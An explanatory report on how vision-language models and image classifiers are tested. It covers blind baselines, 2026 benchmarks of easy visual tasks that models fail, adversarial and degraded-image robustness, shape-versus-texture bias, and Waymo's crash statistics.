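The balancing was incomplete. Workers could not find a suitable second picture for 22 per cent of the questions. "What color is the banana?" was a typical failure, because the collection had few bananas that were not yellow. In about 9 per cent of the pairs they made, both pictures had the same answer. Goyal and colleagues also marked each question separately, so a program trained on the new questions without pictures still scored 43.0 per cent. The contest winner, retrained on the same questions, scored 59.1 per cent, so the gain from vision rose from 12 points to 16.

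Image generators can now produce the missing pictures of bananas. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) pairs each question with one picture that fits the expected answer and two that contradict it, though getting a usable picture sometimes required generating hundreds.

### "Seeing without Looking"

A test might not require a model to find the object in question, even if the model can only guess without the image. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) studied seven open vision-language models, mainly on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Without the image, most of the models scored 50 per cent, the same as guessing, so the wording of the questions alone did not help them answer.

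The researchers then randomly deleted three-quarters of the image tokens, the units in which the language model receives a picture. Two of the models lost only about 3 per cent of their accuracy. This result could be misleading, because the image encoder may already have spread information from each patch to the others, so the researchers also blacked out parts of the picture itself. With three-quarters of the picture black, Qwen3-VL-32B still scored 81 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for the full picture.

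In a more targeted experiment, they used pictures that did contain the object and altered only that part. They blacked out the object's exact shape, blacked out a rectangle around it, or used an image generator to replace it with something unrelated.

| How often the model said the object was there | Qwen3-VL-32B | Gemma-3-12B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 96% | 96% | 97% |
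| Object's shape blacked out | 90% | 83% | 87% |
| Rectangle around it blacked out | 74% | 59% | 71% |
| Object replaced | 35% | 50% | 63% |

The first two alterations are weaker evidence than they seem. A black patch in the shape of a baseball glove, on the hand of a man in a baseball uniform, probably is a baseball glove. Many people would say so, though Lan and colleagues did not test people for comparison. But when the glove was replaced with something else, the right answer was no, and LLaVA still said yes 63 per cent of the time. The models most likely inferred the object partly from its surroundings.

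The models did use some of the detail. Their preference for "yes" over "no" weakened as the evidence was removed, even when their final answer stayed the same. But when Lan and colleagues added "unknown" as an option and withheld the image completely, six of the seven models never chose it, although they had no image to judge from. All seven are fairly small open models, so the exact figures may not apply to the best commercial systems.

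### Popular benchmarks in 2026

Commercial models also do surprisingly well without images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four of them, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six widely used benchmarks and report that they kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy on average when the images were removed. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, GPT-5.1 answered 48 per cent correctly without the images (829 of 1,730) and 76 per cent with them. Guessing among four options would get about 25 per cent right.

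The models often described the missing picture in detail, a behaviour the paper calls a mirage. GPT-5.1 did worse on most kinds of question when the researchers told it there was no image and asked it to guess. A blind baseline therefore depends on the prompt, and a tester who uses only the guessing prompt may set it too low.

Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the commercial models, and beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. The model could not diagnose X-rays it never saw, but it had learned patterns in the test from more than half a million examples, training that the radiologists did not have.

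The proposed fix was to drop every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This removed 77 per cent of MicroVQA, a microscopy test, and GPT-5.1's score on the remaining questions fell from 61.5 to 15.4 per cent. Both figures exaggerate the problem. Even on a flawless test with five options per question, at least one of three models guessing independently would be right on 49 per cent of the questions (1 − 0.8³), and the filter would drop them all. The filter also keeps only questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image, so if the model is unsure and repeats its guess when shown the image, it will be wrong. This may explain why it scored below the 20 per cent expected from chance.

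*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) applied a gentler filter to 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks. Five models answered each question eight times without the image, and the researchers removed the question if average accuracy was above 50 per cent, or above 80 per cent for yes-or-no questions. This still removed 40.7 per cent of the questions. Video tests have the same weakness. According to *Watch Before You Answer* (2026), GPT-5 scored 57.1 per cent on the MMVU benchmark without seeing any video.

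How well models can answer without seeing the image varies a great deal between benchmarks. *SurgCheck* (2026) tested a model trained on questions about surgical images. When asked what action an instrument was performing, it scored 79.4 with the image and 72.6 without it. When the researchers reworded the questions to reveal less, its score fell to 29.7 even with the image. By contrast, models in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) scored 40 to 69 per cent on its basic questions with the image and only 5 to 9 per cent without it. It is therefore possible to write questions that models can rarely guess.

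### What a valid test must control

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a system can tell that a toddler might pull a saucepan off the stove. "Is the child in danger?" is a poor question because people seldom ask it about safe children, so the system could guess the answer from the wording. A better test is to ask "Could the child reach the pan?" about two photographs of the same kitchen, one with the pan at the front of the stove and one with it at the back, and to give credit only if the system answers correctly for both.

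The format can give answers away too. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), one model scored 100 per cent on a multiple-choice task without seeing the images because the answers had a fixed layout, so testers should shuffle them. Testers can also withhold the question, as *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) does with a Polish benchmark. If a system can still choose the right option from the picture and the list of answers, it may not need to understand the question. Edited pictures need particular care because the editing can leave traces. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examined tests of whether models recognise unanswerable questions, and found one where such traces were enough to identify all the unanswerable questions.

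When a system answers wrongly, it may have missed the pan, or it may not know that pans tip. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, separate these causes by first checking whether a model recognises the thing in the picture, and then naming it in the question. A tester could likewise describe the kitchen in words. If the system then predicts the accident correctly, it probably misread the picture. The answer key may also be wrong. Of the 695 questions that all twelve models failed in Yuan and colleagues' audit, more than a quarter were defective.

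People should answer the same questions as the models, with a stated time limit and enough practice to know the format. Otherwise the comparison will have the same problem that ImageNet's had with dog breeds. The photographs should also be new and unpublished, so that no model has trained on them.

Even with all these controls, a test could still cover only which objects are present and where they are. To test inference, the two pictures should contain the same objects but differ in what explains the event. In one, the woman drops her shopping while looking at the child. In the other, she is looking down at a bag whose bottom has just split. The object labels would be the same for both pictures, so a system would need more than those labels to explain why the shopping is on the floor.

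## What the newest models still fail to see

In 2026, four research groups published benchmarks of visual questions that most people find easy. When the benchmarks came out, the best model failed about a third of the questions on one and nine-tenths on another. Three of the benchmarks mainly test whether a model can follow, match, count or read things visible in the picture. The fourth tests whether it can make inferences from the picture.

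### Following lines and matching shapes

*Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) introduced 388 puzzles modelled on textbooks for children under 12 and on standard tests of visual development. The puzzles were chosen to need little language or knowledge. In one, winding lines connect a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to coloured bins, and the model has to say which bin each item goes into. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview described a route for every line but switched lines at a crossing, so it swapped the bins for the cup and the apple core.

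Gemini still did best, with an average of 49.7 per cent over three attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 34.4 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2. Sixteen adults, all with university degrees, averaged 94.1 per cent. Gemini's scores varied widely by type of puzzle, with 68 per cent on patterns that follow a logical rule but only 20.5 per cent on counting stacked blocks, some hidden behind others. The adults made no mistakes on either type.

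Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the puzzles to 80 children. Gemini scored higher than the average three-year-old but about 20 points lower than the average six-year-old, and most other models scored lower than the three-year-olds. These age comparisons are rough, because 20 points is only four puzzles and all the children came from one school.

In July, *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduced ActiveVision, a set of puzzles that look more like photographs. A program first draws an exact diagram that determines the correct answer, such as a tangled curve with labelled points. An image generator then turns the diagram into a realistic scene, in this case a rope lying on driftwood. The test-taker has to follow the rope from a green "S" to its far end and list the labels in order.

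ActiveVision has 17 tasks with five items each, and only exact matches count as correct. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, got 9 of the 85 items right (10.6 per cent) and none right on 11 of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 got three right. No model solved any of the rope items. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent and took about half a minute per item. With so few items, GPT-5.5's true success rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 19 per cent, and the models' ranking means little, but all of them scored far below the people.

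### Counting and reading

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), published in November, covers a wider range of skills with 2,876 short-answer questions. A model gets credit for a question if any one of its three attempts is right. Under this generous rule, a model guessing at random between two possible answers would get credit 87.5 per cent of the time. GPT-6 Astra still scored only 65.6 per cent, just ahead of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max at 63.9 per cent.

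The results by ability are more informative than the total. The table compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

| Ability | Questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising shapes | 247 | 61.9% | 89.9% |
| Tracing lines | 25 | 28.0% | 84.0% |
| Recognising mirror images | 64 | 50.0% | 79.7% |
| Reading charts | 475 | 55.8% | 78.7% |
| Judging direction from another viewpoint | 108 | 23.1% | 56.5% |
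| Reading the content of text | 137 | 16.8% | 45.3% |
| Counting | 131 | 10.7% | 27.5% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 27.5 per cent on counting, the best of the eight models tested. One counting question showed a mass of coloured rings, and the task was to count those that were exactly the same colour as the ring in a red box. The correct answer was 106, and GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121 in its three attempts.

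Su and colleagues report no overall human score, but they kept a question only if three reviewers had each answered it correctly within 60 seconds. They say they also removed or simplified questions that needed extensive counting. It is hard to see how a question with the answer 106 met that standard, so some of the counting questions may test patience as much as sight.

The models also miscount smaller numbers of items. On ActiveVision's counting tasks, they tended to count too few, and they missed a larger share in more crowded scenes.

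### Inferring what a picture implies

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, October 2026) contains 522 questions about 288 pictures and 234 silent video clips. The team rejected questions that could be answered just by looking closely, because they wanted to test inference rather than eyesight. One question is whether the letter T, if it fell straight down from the shop's sign in a photograph of a Wal-Mart, would land on the stop sign. GPT-6 Astra answered yes, because the T was vertically aligned with the stop sign. The correct answer is no, because the stop sign is not directly underneath. Objects can line up in a picture and still be far apart in depth, and mistakes of this kind made up about 9 per cent of the failures that Guo and colleagues analysed.

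The models answered in their own words, and Claude Opus 5 marked an answer correct only if it included every required point. GPT-6 Astra averaged 53.6 per cent over three attempts. It scored 6.6 per cent without the pictures and videos, so guessing explains little of its result. Twenty people answered under the same conditions and scored 93.1 per cent. By 22 October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was slightly ahead of GPT-6 Astra on Scale Labs' leaderboard, at 55.4 per cent, but each score has a margin of error of about four points, so the two are effectively tied.

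Most models did worst on social questions, such as who is paying least attention in a meeting. GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 per cent on these and 58.2 per cent on questions about causes and timing. People also found the social questions harder, but got 89.1 per cent right.

A few questions test something other than inference. One shows a pile of debris and asks what caused it. GPT-6 Astra answered that an earthquake did, but the reference answer is that the picture does not show the cause. A model could interpret the picture correctly and still fail this question because it tends to guess rather than express uncertainty.

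None of the results on these four benchmarks includes Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026.

### How fast the scores are rising

Models have had the longest time to improve on BabyVision. By June 2026 the benchmark-tracking website LLM Stats listed Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 68.5 per cent. The gap between the best model and the adults had shrunk from 44 points to 26 in about five months. Some of this improvement may come from training on similar puzzles. Chen and colleagues, several of whom work at Moonshot AI, had assembled 1,400 training examples in the same way as the test.

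Humanity's Sixth Sense is too new to have earlier results for comparison, but Guo and colleagues tested several generations of models on it at once. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the leading models Zhang and colleagues tested in July, scored 23.5 per cent. Its successors, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, scored 30.5 and 44.6 per cent.

The gap between models and people has closed on at least one test of spatial reasoning. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players aren't told the rules or the goal and have to work them out by making moves and watching what changes. When the test launched earlier in 2026, an online article by Lao Guo's Learning Space reported that 486 people had between them solved all of its more than 150 puzzles, while no model scored above 0.37 per cent. The September announcement of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave the model's score as 99.9 per cent.

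A program can list the colour of every cell in a 4,096-cell grid without losing any information, but no such complete list is practical for a photograph of a rope on driftwood. GPT-6 Astra's success on the grid games therefore suggests that much of the remaining difficulty lies in getting information out of pictures rather than in reasoning about space. The games also leave out depth and hidden objects, which cause many of the errors on photographs.

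### Detail lost before the reasoning starts

One explanation is that the image encoder loses details before the language model can reason about them. Training favours whatever helps the system produce good captions and answers, which seldom depend on whether an outline bulges slightly to the left. If the encoder drops the bulge, the language model cannot recover it, however long it reasons.

Results on BabyVision's matching puzzles fit this account. The best model scored 26.5 per cent at finding identical figures among very similar ones, while adults scored 80 per cent.

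Better evidence comes from giving a model more visual information and checking whether its score improves. Guo and colleagues did this by varying the number of video frames a model received. GPT-6 Astra scored 33.8 per cent with at most 10 frames per clip and 51.7 per cent with up to 500. Guo and colleagues also let models crop and enlarge parts of a picture, so that more patches covered the same area. On the same questions, failures from missing the decisive clue fell from 154 to 110, and those from misidentifying a person or object fell from 181 to 147. In some cases the models with these tools also did far more reasoning, so some of the improvement may not come from the extra detail.

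### Putting shapes into words

A second explanation is that, after encoding an image, a model reasons about it by writing text. To choose a missing jigsaw piece, it may describe each candidate and then compare the descriptions, whereas a person compares the shapes directly. In one BabyVision puzzle, Gemini wrote that some pieces had a "shoulder" and another a narrow "neck", and picked the wrong piece. A precise description would often be impractically long. For example, Zhang and colleagues point out that twenty dots scattered over a page have 190 pairwise relations.

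Models tend to score better when words are enough to describe the problem. The best scores on BabyVision's rotating-pattern and logical-pattern tasks were around 70 per cent, far higher than on its stacked-block tasks. A rule such as "turn it a quarter clockwise each time" is easier to put into words than the position of every hidden block.

If having to answer in words were the main obstacle, systems that can draw their answers should do much better. Chen and colleagues adapted 280 of the puzzles for image generators, which had to trace the path or circle the difference on the picture. The best of three scored 18.3 per cent, and none completed a maze. This comparison cannot settle the question, because image generators are different programs from the models that answered in words. But it makes the explanation less convincing, because the other evidence for it is mainly models' written reasoning,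 which may not reflect how they reached their answers.

### Looking once

People take in a complicated picture piece by piece. Someone following a rope looks at the next crossing, decides which strand continues, and moves their eyes along it. Most current models receive the picture once, as a fixed set of tokens, before they begin to answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that models fail at ActiveVision because they don't keep going back to the picture as people do. They accept that the design does not rule this out, since a model can draw on different image tokens with each word it writes, but whether models do so in practice is an open question.

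The models undercount crowded scenes, as one would expect from a quick glance. Their results on two tasks that required them to say which parts of two similar panels differed also fit that pattern. Depending on the model and its reasoning setting, they missed between 73 and 100 per cent of the real differences, and in several runs they answered "none" almost every time.

A failure to look again explains the path-following results less well. Models usually went wrong within the first one or two steps, but if they lacked only the habit of looking again, they should get the first few steps right and lose their way later. The early errors suggest that models have trouble reading even a small part of the picture, which the loss of detail would explain better.

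### Seeing something and answering against it

A model may also extract the right information but fail to use it. *Seeing Is Not Enough* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in September with ambiguous questions, such as "What color is the car?" when a picture shows cars of several colours. Five models gave a single answer in at least 95 per cent of cases. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 mini to list the candidates first, it still settled on one answer 55 per cent of the time. When they marked the candidates on the picture and required the model to inspect them, judge whether only one fitted, and then decide, the figure fell to 9 per cent. The marks alone made no difference, so the model's problem was not a lack of visual information.

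This experiment shows that models can answer wrongly for reasons other than misperceiving the scene, but it exaggerates the problem. When asked about "the car", many people would also choose the most prominent one, assuming the questioner meant that one.

Expectations can produce a similar result. One HumanSightBench picture has a speech bubble that says "cirto". GPT-6 Astra and three other models read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", on every attempt. Their answers don't show whether they failed to register the letters or registered them and corrected the spelling.

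Guo and colleagues tried to measure how common each kind of failure is by using Claude Opus 5 to assign causes to 8,573 wrong answers. It attributed 53 per cent to misreading something visible, 41 per cent to missing something the scene implied, and only 5 per cent to faulty reasoning from correct facts. These figures are less reliable than they look because Claude had only the question, the model's answer and the reference answer, not the picture.

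### More reasoning time and image tools

More reasoning helped very little on ActiveVision, which suggests that models don't fail merely because they answer too hastily. Raising GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to its highest setting increased its score from 2.4 to 10.6 per cent and its cost per item nearly a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 did not improve even when Zhang and colleagues spent 31 times as much per item.

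The effect was larger on Humanity's Sixth Sense, at least for one model. GPT-6 Astra gained 8 to 16 points, depending on question type, when moved from its lowest setting to its highest. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the change ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 6.

Tools made more difference. In both studies, researchers ran models inside coding agents, which can write and run programs to crop, enlarge or measure an image and then inspect the result.

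| Model | Test | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | ActiveVision | 2.4% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | ActiveVision | 10.6% | 37.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | ActiveVision | 3.5% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Humanity's Sixth Sense (388 questions) | 28.4% | 35.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Humanity's Sixth Sense (388 questions) | 30.8% | 51.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Humanity's Sixth Sense (388 questions) | 41.2% | 57.7% |
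| GPT-6 Astra | Humanity's Sixth Sense (388 questions) | 54.4% | 59.3% |

Fable 5's jump on ActiveVision is remarkable, but even with tools it solved only half the items, taking about 14 minutes and $7.63 of computing per item. Agents did best where a program could do the comparing, for example by cutting out a template and measuring it against each candidate. They did badly at following paths, and none solved any item that required counting tangled loops.

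A tool can also misread a picture, and the agent then has to notice the error. In one ActiveVision maze, an agent's program classified a shadowed hedge as part of the path. The agent accepted the resulting route, although a glance at the picture would have shown that it ran through the hedge.

Examining the image more closely with tools did not help with depth. In Guo and colleagues' analysis, the number of failures caused by treating objects that overlap in the picture as aligned in space went from 102 to 101. One question was where a light bulb would land if it fell from above a bald man with red glasses. Without tools, Claude Opus 5 correctly answered "behind him" on all three attempts. With tools, it measured the bulb's position to a fraction of a pixel, drew a vertical line down the picture, and concluded that the bulb would land on his head. It had considered that the bulb might be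 hanging behind him, but relied on its measurement.

### How much to read into the gap

A benchmark can make models look worse than they are if its makers select the questions that models fail. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the testers then drop 80 of those as too easy. It now scores 10 out of 20, or 50 per cent, although its ability has not changed. Su and colleagues say that they removed questions models had already mastered, but they do not say which models they used or where they set the threshold. HumanSightBench's overall score is therefore a poor guide to how often models go wrong in everyday use, as Su and colleagues acknowledge.

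This complaint applies less to the other three benchmarks. BabyVision's puzzles are modeled on children's materials, a program generates ActiveVision's items from random shapes, and human reviewers decided which questions entered Humanity's Sixth Sense. None of the three papers describes dropping items because models got them right. But researchers can also select for model failures by choosing the kind of task. Zhang and colleagues designed their tasks to be hard to describe in words, and few people need to trace a rope through a dozen crossings in daily life.

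Question selection can also raise human scores. Guo and colleagues kept only 522 of 3,466 draft questions, and three reviewers in turn had to agree on each one. This removed questions on which sensible people disagree, so people would probably score below 93.1 per cent on a random set of questions about everyday scenes. Models might score lower too, so the effect on the gap is unclear.

The human samples are small, with only three people for ActiveVision. That would be far too few to support a gap of five points, but the actual gap is 85 points, and the three individual scores were close together, at 97.6, 96.5 and 94.1 per cent. If a fourth person had got every item wrong, the human average would still have been 72 per cent. The sample is large enough to show that people are much better at these puzzles than the models tested, but too small to measure how much adults differ.

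Such gaps may close quickly. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to almost perfect within months, and GPT-6 Astra traces lines far better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. This is a good reason not to predict that models will still fail these tests in a year or two. It is weaker evidence of what they can do now, because a higher score on one test does not always carry over to another. Kimi K2.6 reached 68.5 per cent on BabyVision, where following lines is one of the main skills, but solved 48 per cent of HumanSightBench's line-tracing questions, with three attempts at each.

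## Robustness and reliability in unfamiliar scenes

Moving a vision system from a test to the real world is a bigger change than moving it from one test to another. A system that does well on benchmark photographs may fail on a street unlike any in its training data, in fog, or when someone deliberately tries to confuse it. Researchers use "robust" for all three cases, but a system can handle one and not the others.

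### Unusual, degraded and altered images

A naturally unusual scene, such as a chair lying on its side in a bath, differs from most of the system's training data, though nobody has tampered with it. A degraded image may show an ordinary scene, but fog, motion blur or a dirty lens has removed some of the information. An altered image contains a change that somebody chose because it makes the system fail, such as stickers on a stop sign or a faint pattern of pixel changes that a person wouldn't notice.

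For unusual and degraded images, testers usually report average accuracy over a collection of pictures. This is reasonable because fog does not adapt itself to a system's weaknesses. An attacker does, and can try many alterations before using the one that works. For altered images, testers therefore measure the worst case, which they call adversarial accuracy:

adversarial accuracy = number of items answered correctly under every allowed alteration ÷ total number of items

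Suppose a test has four pictures, and the attacker may leave a picture alone, darken it slightly or rotate it slightly.

| Picture | Unchanged | Darkened | Rotated | Counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | Right | Right | Right | Yes |
| Kettle | Right | Right | Wrong | No |
| Dog | Right | Wrong | Right | No |
| Bicycle | Right | Right | Right | Yes |

The system is right on all four unchanged pictures, so its ordinary accuracy is 100 per cent. Overall, it gets 10 out of 12 right, or 83 per cent. But it is right under every alteration for only the bus and the bicycle, so its adversarial accuracy is 50 per cent. Allowing a fourth alteration could lower this figure but never raise it, so an adversarial accuracy is meaningless unless the tester states which alterations are allowed.

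A common robustness test uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. Each picture is made up of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. An attacker may raise or lower each number by up to 8, which gives about 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions of a single picture. Nobody can check them all, so testers run a program that searches for a version the system gets wrong. If the search fails, a better one might have succeeded, so the measured score is an upper limit on the true one. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recently published defences and got past six completely and one in part.

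Progress on adversarial accuracy, which forecasters have also tried to predict, has been slow. The best programs have an ordinary accuracy of nearly 100 per cent on CIFAR-10, but when Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) set a record for adversarial accuracy in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, it was 74 per cent. They estimated that people would reach only about 90 per cent, because some of the altered pictures no longer show what their labels claim. A fair target is therefore below 100 per cent, but the record was still well short of it.

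### Why 99.9 per cent can be too low

Average accuracy is a sensible measure when mistakes do little harm. The owner of a program that sorts holiday photographs will hardly mind if it mislabels one in a thousand. But a car that misreads one scene in a thousand is dangerous, because it encounters a thousand scenes very quickly and one serious mistake can kill someone.

If a system is right on each scene with probability p, and the scenes are independent, its chance of getting through n scenes without an error is:

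P(no errors) = pⁿ

| Accuracy per scene | Expected errors in 1,000 scenes | Chance of no errors in 1,000 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.999% | 0.01 | 99% |

The second and fourth rows differ in accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which would look like a tie on an ordinary leaderboard.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but an error on one scene often makes an error on the next more likely. Fog that hides one pedestrian will probably hide the next few. Suppose a fleet makes 100 trips of 1,000 scenes each and is right 99.9 per cent of the time, for a total of 100 errors. If the errors are independent, about 63 trips will contain at least one. If they come in runs of ten, each within a single trip, at most ten trips will contain errors, but each of those will contain at least ten. In that case the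 formula underestimates both the chance of an error-free trip and the number of errors in a trip that has any.

Errors may also depend on the type of scene. If one scene in a thousand contains roadworks, a system could fail in all of those scenes and still be right 99.9 per cent of the time. Its accuracy would be the same as if its errors were spread evenly across scenes, but a passenger whose route to work passed roadworks would be in danger every day.

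Shared errors also make backup systems less effective. Two systems that each fail once in a thousand scenes will fail together once in a million if their errors are independent, but once in a thousand if they fail on the same scenes. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) found that most image-recognition networks tended to make the same mistakes as each other, even when their designs and training were very different. Adding a second network of a similar kind may therefore improve safety much less than it would if the errors were independent.

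### Odd angles and damaged photographs

Neural networks looked fragile in the first large tests on unusual and degraded images. For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid people to photograph things in their own homes, from requested angles and in unexpected places, such as a hammer on a bed. The best image classifiers of the time did 40 to 45 per cent worse on these pictures than on standard tests. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), Hendrycks and Dietterich damaged ImageNet photographs in 15 ways, including blur, snow and heavy compression, at five strengths each. Although networks had become far more accurate on clean photographs since 2012, the researchers found almost no improvement in their robustness to damage relative to that accuracy.

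*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared an ordinary ImageNet classifier with CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures and their captions. Both scored 76.2 per cent on ImageNet, a standard benchmark. On ObjectNet, which contains unusual photographs, the ordinary classifier scored 32.6 per cent and CLIP scored 72.3 per cent.

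One explanation is that CLIP's 400 million training images from the web include many chairs on their sides. If so, CLIP did better partly because the scenes were more familiar to it, and not only because it handled unfamiliar scenes well. This distinction doesn't matter for most practical purposes, but it does matter for predicting how the model will perform on something truly rare.

The gap between people and neural networks on degraded images also narrowed. Geirhos and colleagues collected 85,120 judgements from 90 people on distorted pictures, and the best networks beat the people on most of the image sets. The people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, but a few years earlier networks had done worse than people given that little time.

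Tests of recognition across viewpoints have since become more exact. *ShapeY* (Nam, Rios and Mel, 2026) uses 68,200 greyscale pictures, 341 for each of 200 three-dimensional objects rendered from many angles. The test takes one picture and checks whether the picture a network treats as most similar shows the same object. Because the pictures have no colour or background, a network cannot use a shared kitchen background to match two views of a chair.

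### Recognising a cat from its outline

People can identify a cat from its shadow. Neural networks have long been worse at this, and the usual explanation is that they rely on texture, such as fur, while people rely on shape.

The best-known evidence that image-recognition networks favour texture over shape comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). The researchers first tested networks on silhouettes and line drawings, and the networks did much worse than people. This was weak evidence of a preference for texture, because the networks had trained on photographs and might fail on any drawing. The researchers therefore made fairly natural-looking pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9 per cent of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 17.2 per cent for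 a network called VGG-16.

In September 2026 Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a much broader comparison in the journal *iScience*. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) describes how they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories to separate visual clues that normally appear together in a photograph. Some became solid black silhouettes, which kept only the outline. Others showed only a texture, such as fur with no visible edge. In a third kind, many small objects filled the picture, which preserved the inner details but not the usual outline.

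The team showed the pictures to human volunteers and to more than 200 networks that varied widely in design and training method. The networks consistently did worse than the people when only the overall outline could identify the object, and none fully reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all the conditions. Rhein-Zeitung's *Mensch besser als KI* (2026) gives the example of a cat that became a "crossword puzzle".

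The result comes from many networks, so it is unlikely to reflect a quirk of one design. The silhouettes still have the drawback that the 2018 researchers pointed out, which is that networks train mostly on photographs, while people grow up with shadows, road signs and picture books. The failure still shows a lack of robustness, because robustness means coping with unfamiliar pictures. But it doesn't show whether the networks are unable to use outlines or have just trained on too few of them.

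*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, published in 2026, measures a similar gap, also using pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another. Without shading to suggest depth, people named the shape correctly in 87 per cent of trials. Five leading networks named the shape in 35 per cent of trials on average and the texture in 27 per cent. The tests were not identical, since the people were told which feature to name, but even with either answer counted as correct, the networks scored only 61 per cent, well below the people's score for shape alone.

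A measure of bias can mislead, because a network can lose its preference for texture without becoming good at recognising shape. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 44 per cent matched the texture, so these networks preferred shape slightly, unlike VGG-16. They still failed to recognise the shape about two times in three.

People can recognize objects even when most of the outline is missing. For *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) broke the outlines of objects into scattered fragments and showed them to 50 people, who remained highly accurate with few fragments left. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,038 neural networks were tested, and that the objects came from 12 categories, including bananas and shovels. Most of the networks did little better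 than guessing. Only those trained on billions of pictures began to approach human accuracy.

### Whether training can fix it

*200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026) presents the *iScience* result as a structural problem that more data will not solve, then gives the way networks are trained as the leading explanation. These are different claims, because if training is at fault, different training might help.

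In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) defends the structural view more carefully, for purely feed-forward convolutional networks. In these networks, information passes through the layers in one direction, and the early layers combine only neighbouring parts of the picture. Kayyam argues that this design favours local texture over the whole form, whatever the training data, and that only new designs can change this.

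*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) had already tested that claim directly. It kept a standard network of this family, ResNet-50, and changed its training to imitate how a child's sight develops. The network started with blurred, faint, nearly colourless pictures, which gradually became sharper. Blurring removes textures such as fur and feathers, so an outline is often the most useful clue left. On pictures whose shape and texture suggested different objects, the resulting network relied on shape far more than the same design with ordinary training, and more than every other model in the comparison, including vision-language models. This is strong evidence that the design alone does not determine the bias, but it does not show that the network recognises silhouettes as well as people do.

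Researchers also dispute whether "texture" is the right diagnosis. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) removed one kind of information at a time from images and measured how much of its original accuracy a ResNet-50 kept. It kept 80 per cent when the texture was smoothed away, and 83 per cent when the picture was cut into a three-by-three grid and shuffled, which destroys the overall shape. With a six-by-six grid, which also breaks up smaller parts such as an ear or a wheel, it kept only 28 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for people.

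The numbers fit the *iScience* study quite well, although the title seems to contradict it. A network that keeps 83 per cent of its accuracy on shuffled pictures evidently does not need the overall outline much. It seems to recognise a cat by its ears, eyes and whiskers, and a silhouette removes most of those. So there is good evidence that networks are weak at recognising overall shape, but the popular explanation that they rely only on surface texture is too simple.

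It is harder to judge how much this matters outside the laboratory. Voss suggests that a network might miss a partly hidden pedestrian or a car in fog. That is plausible, but Kato and He's pictures contained neither, and fog blurs outlines as well as hiding texture. Newer systems may also struggle less. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on Su and colleagues' questions about shapes.

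### Waymo's crash record

Driverless cars are the largest field test of machine perception, and Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has published the most favourable results. It analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

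The cars' crash record is much better evidence of reliability than any laboratory benchmark. The cars had to deal with rain, cyclists and double-parked vans as they came, and nobody chose the scenes for their difficulty or dropped the awkward ones. The count also includes crashes that other drivers caused.

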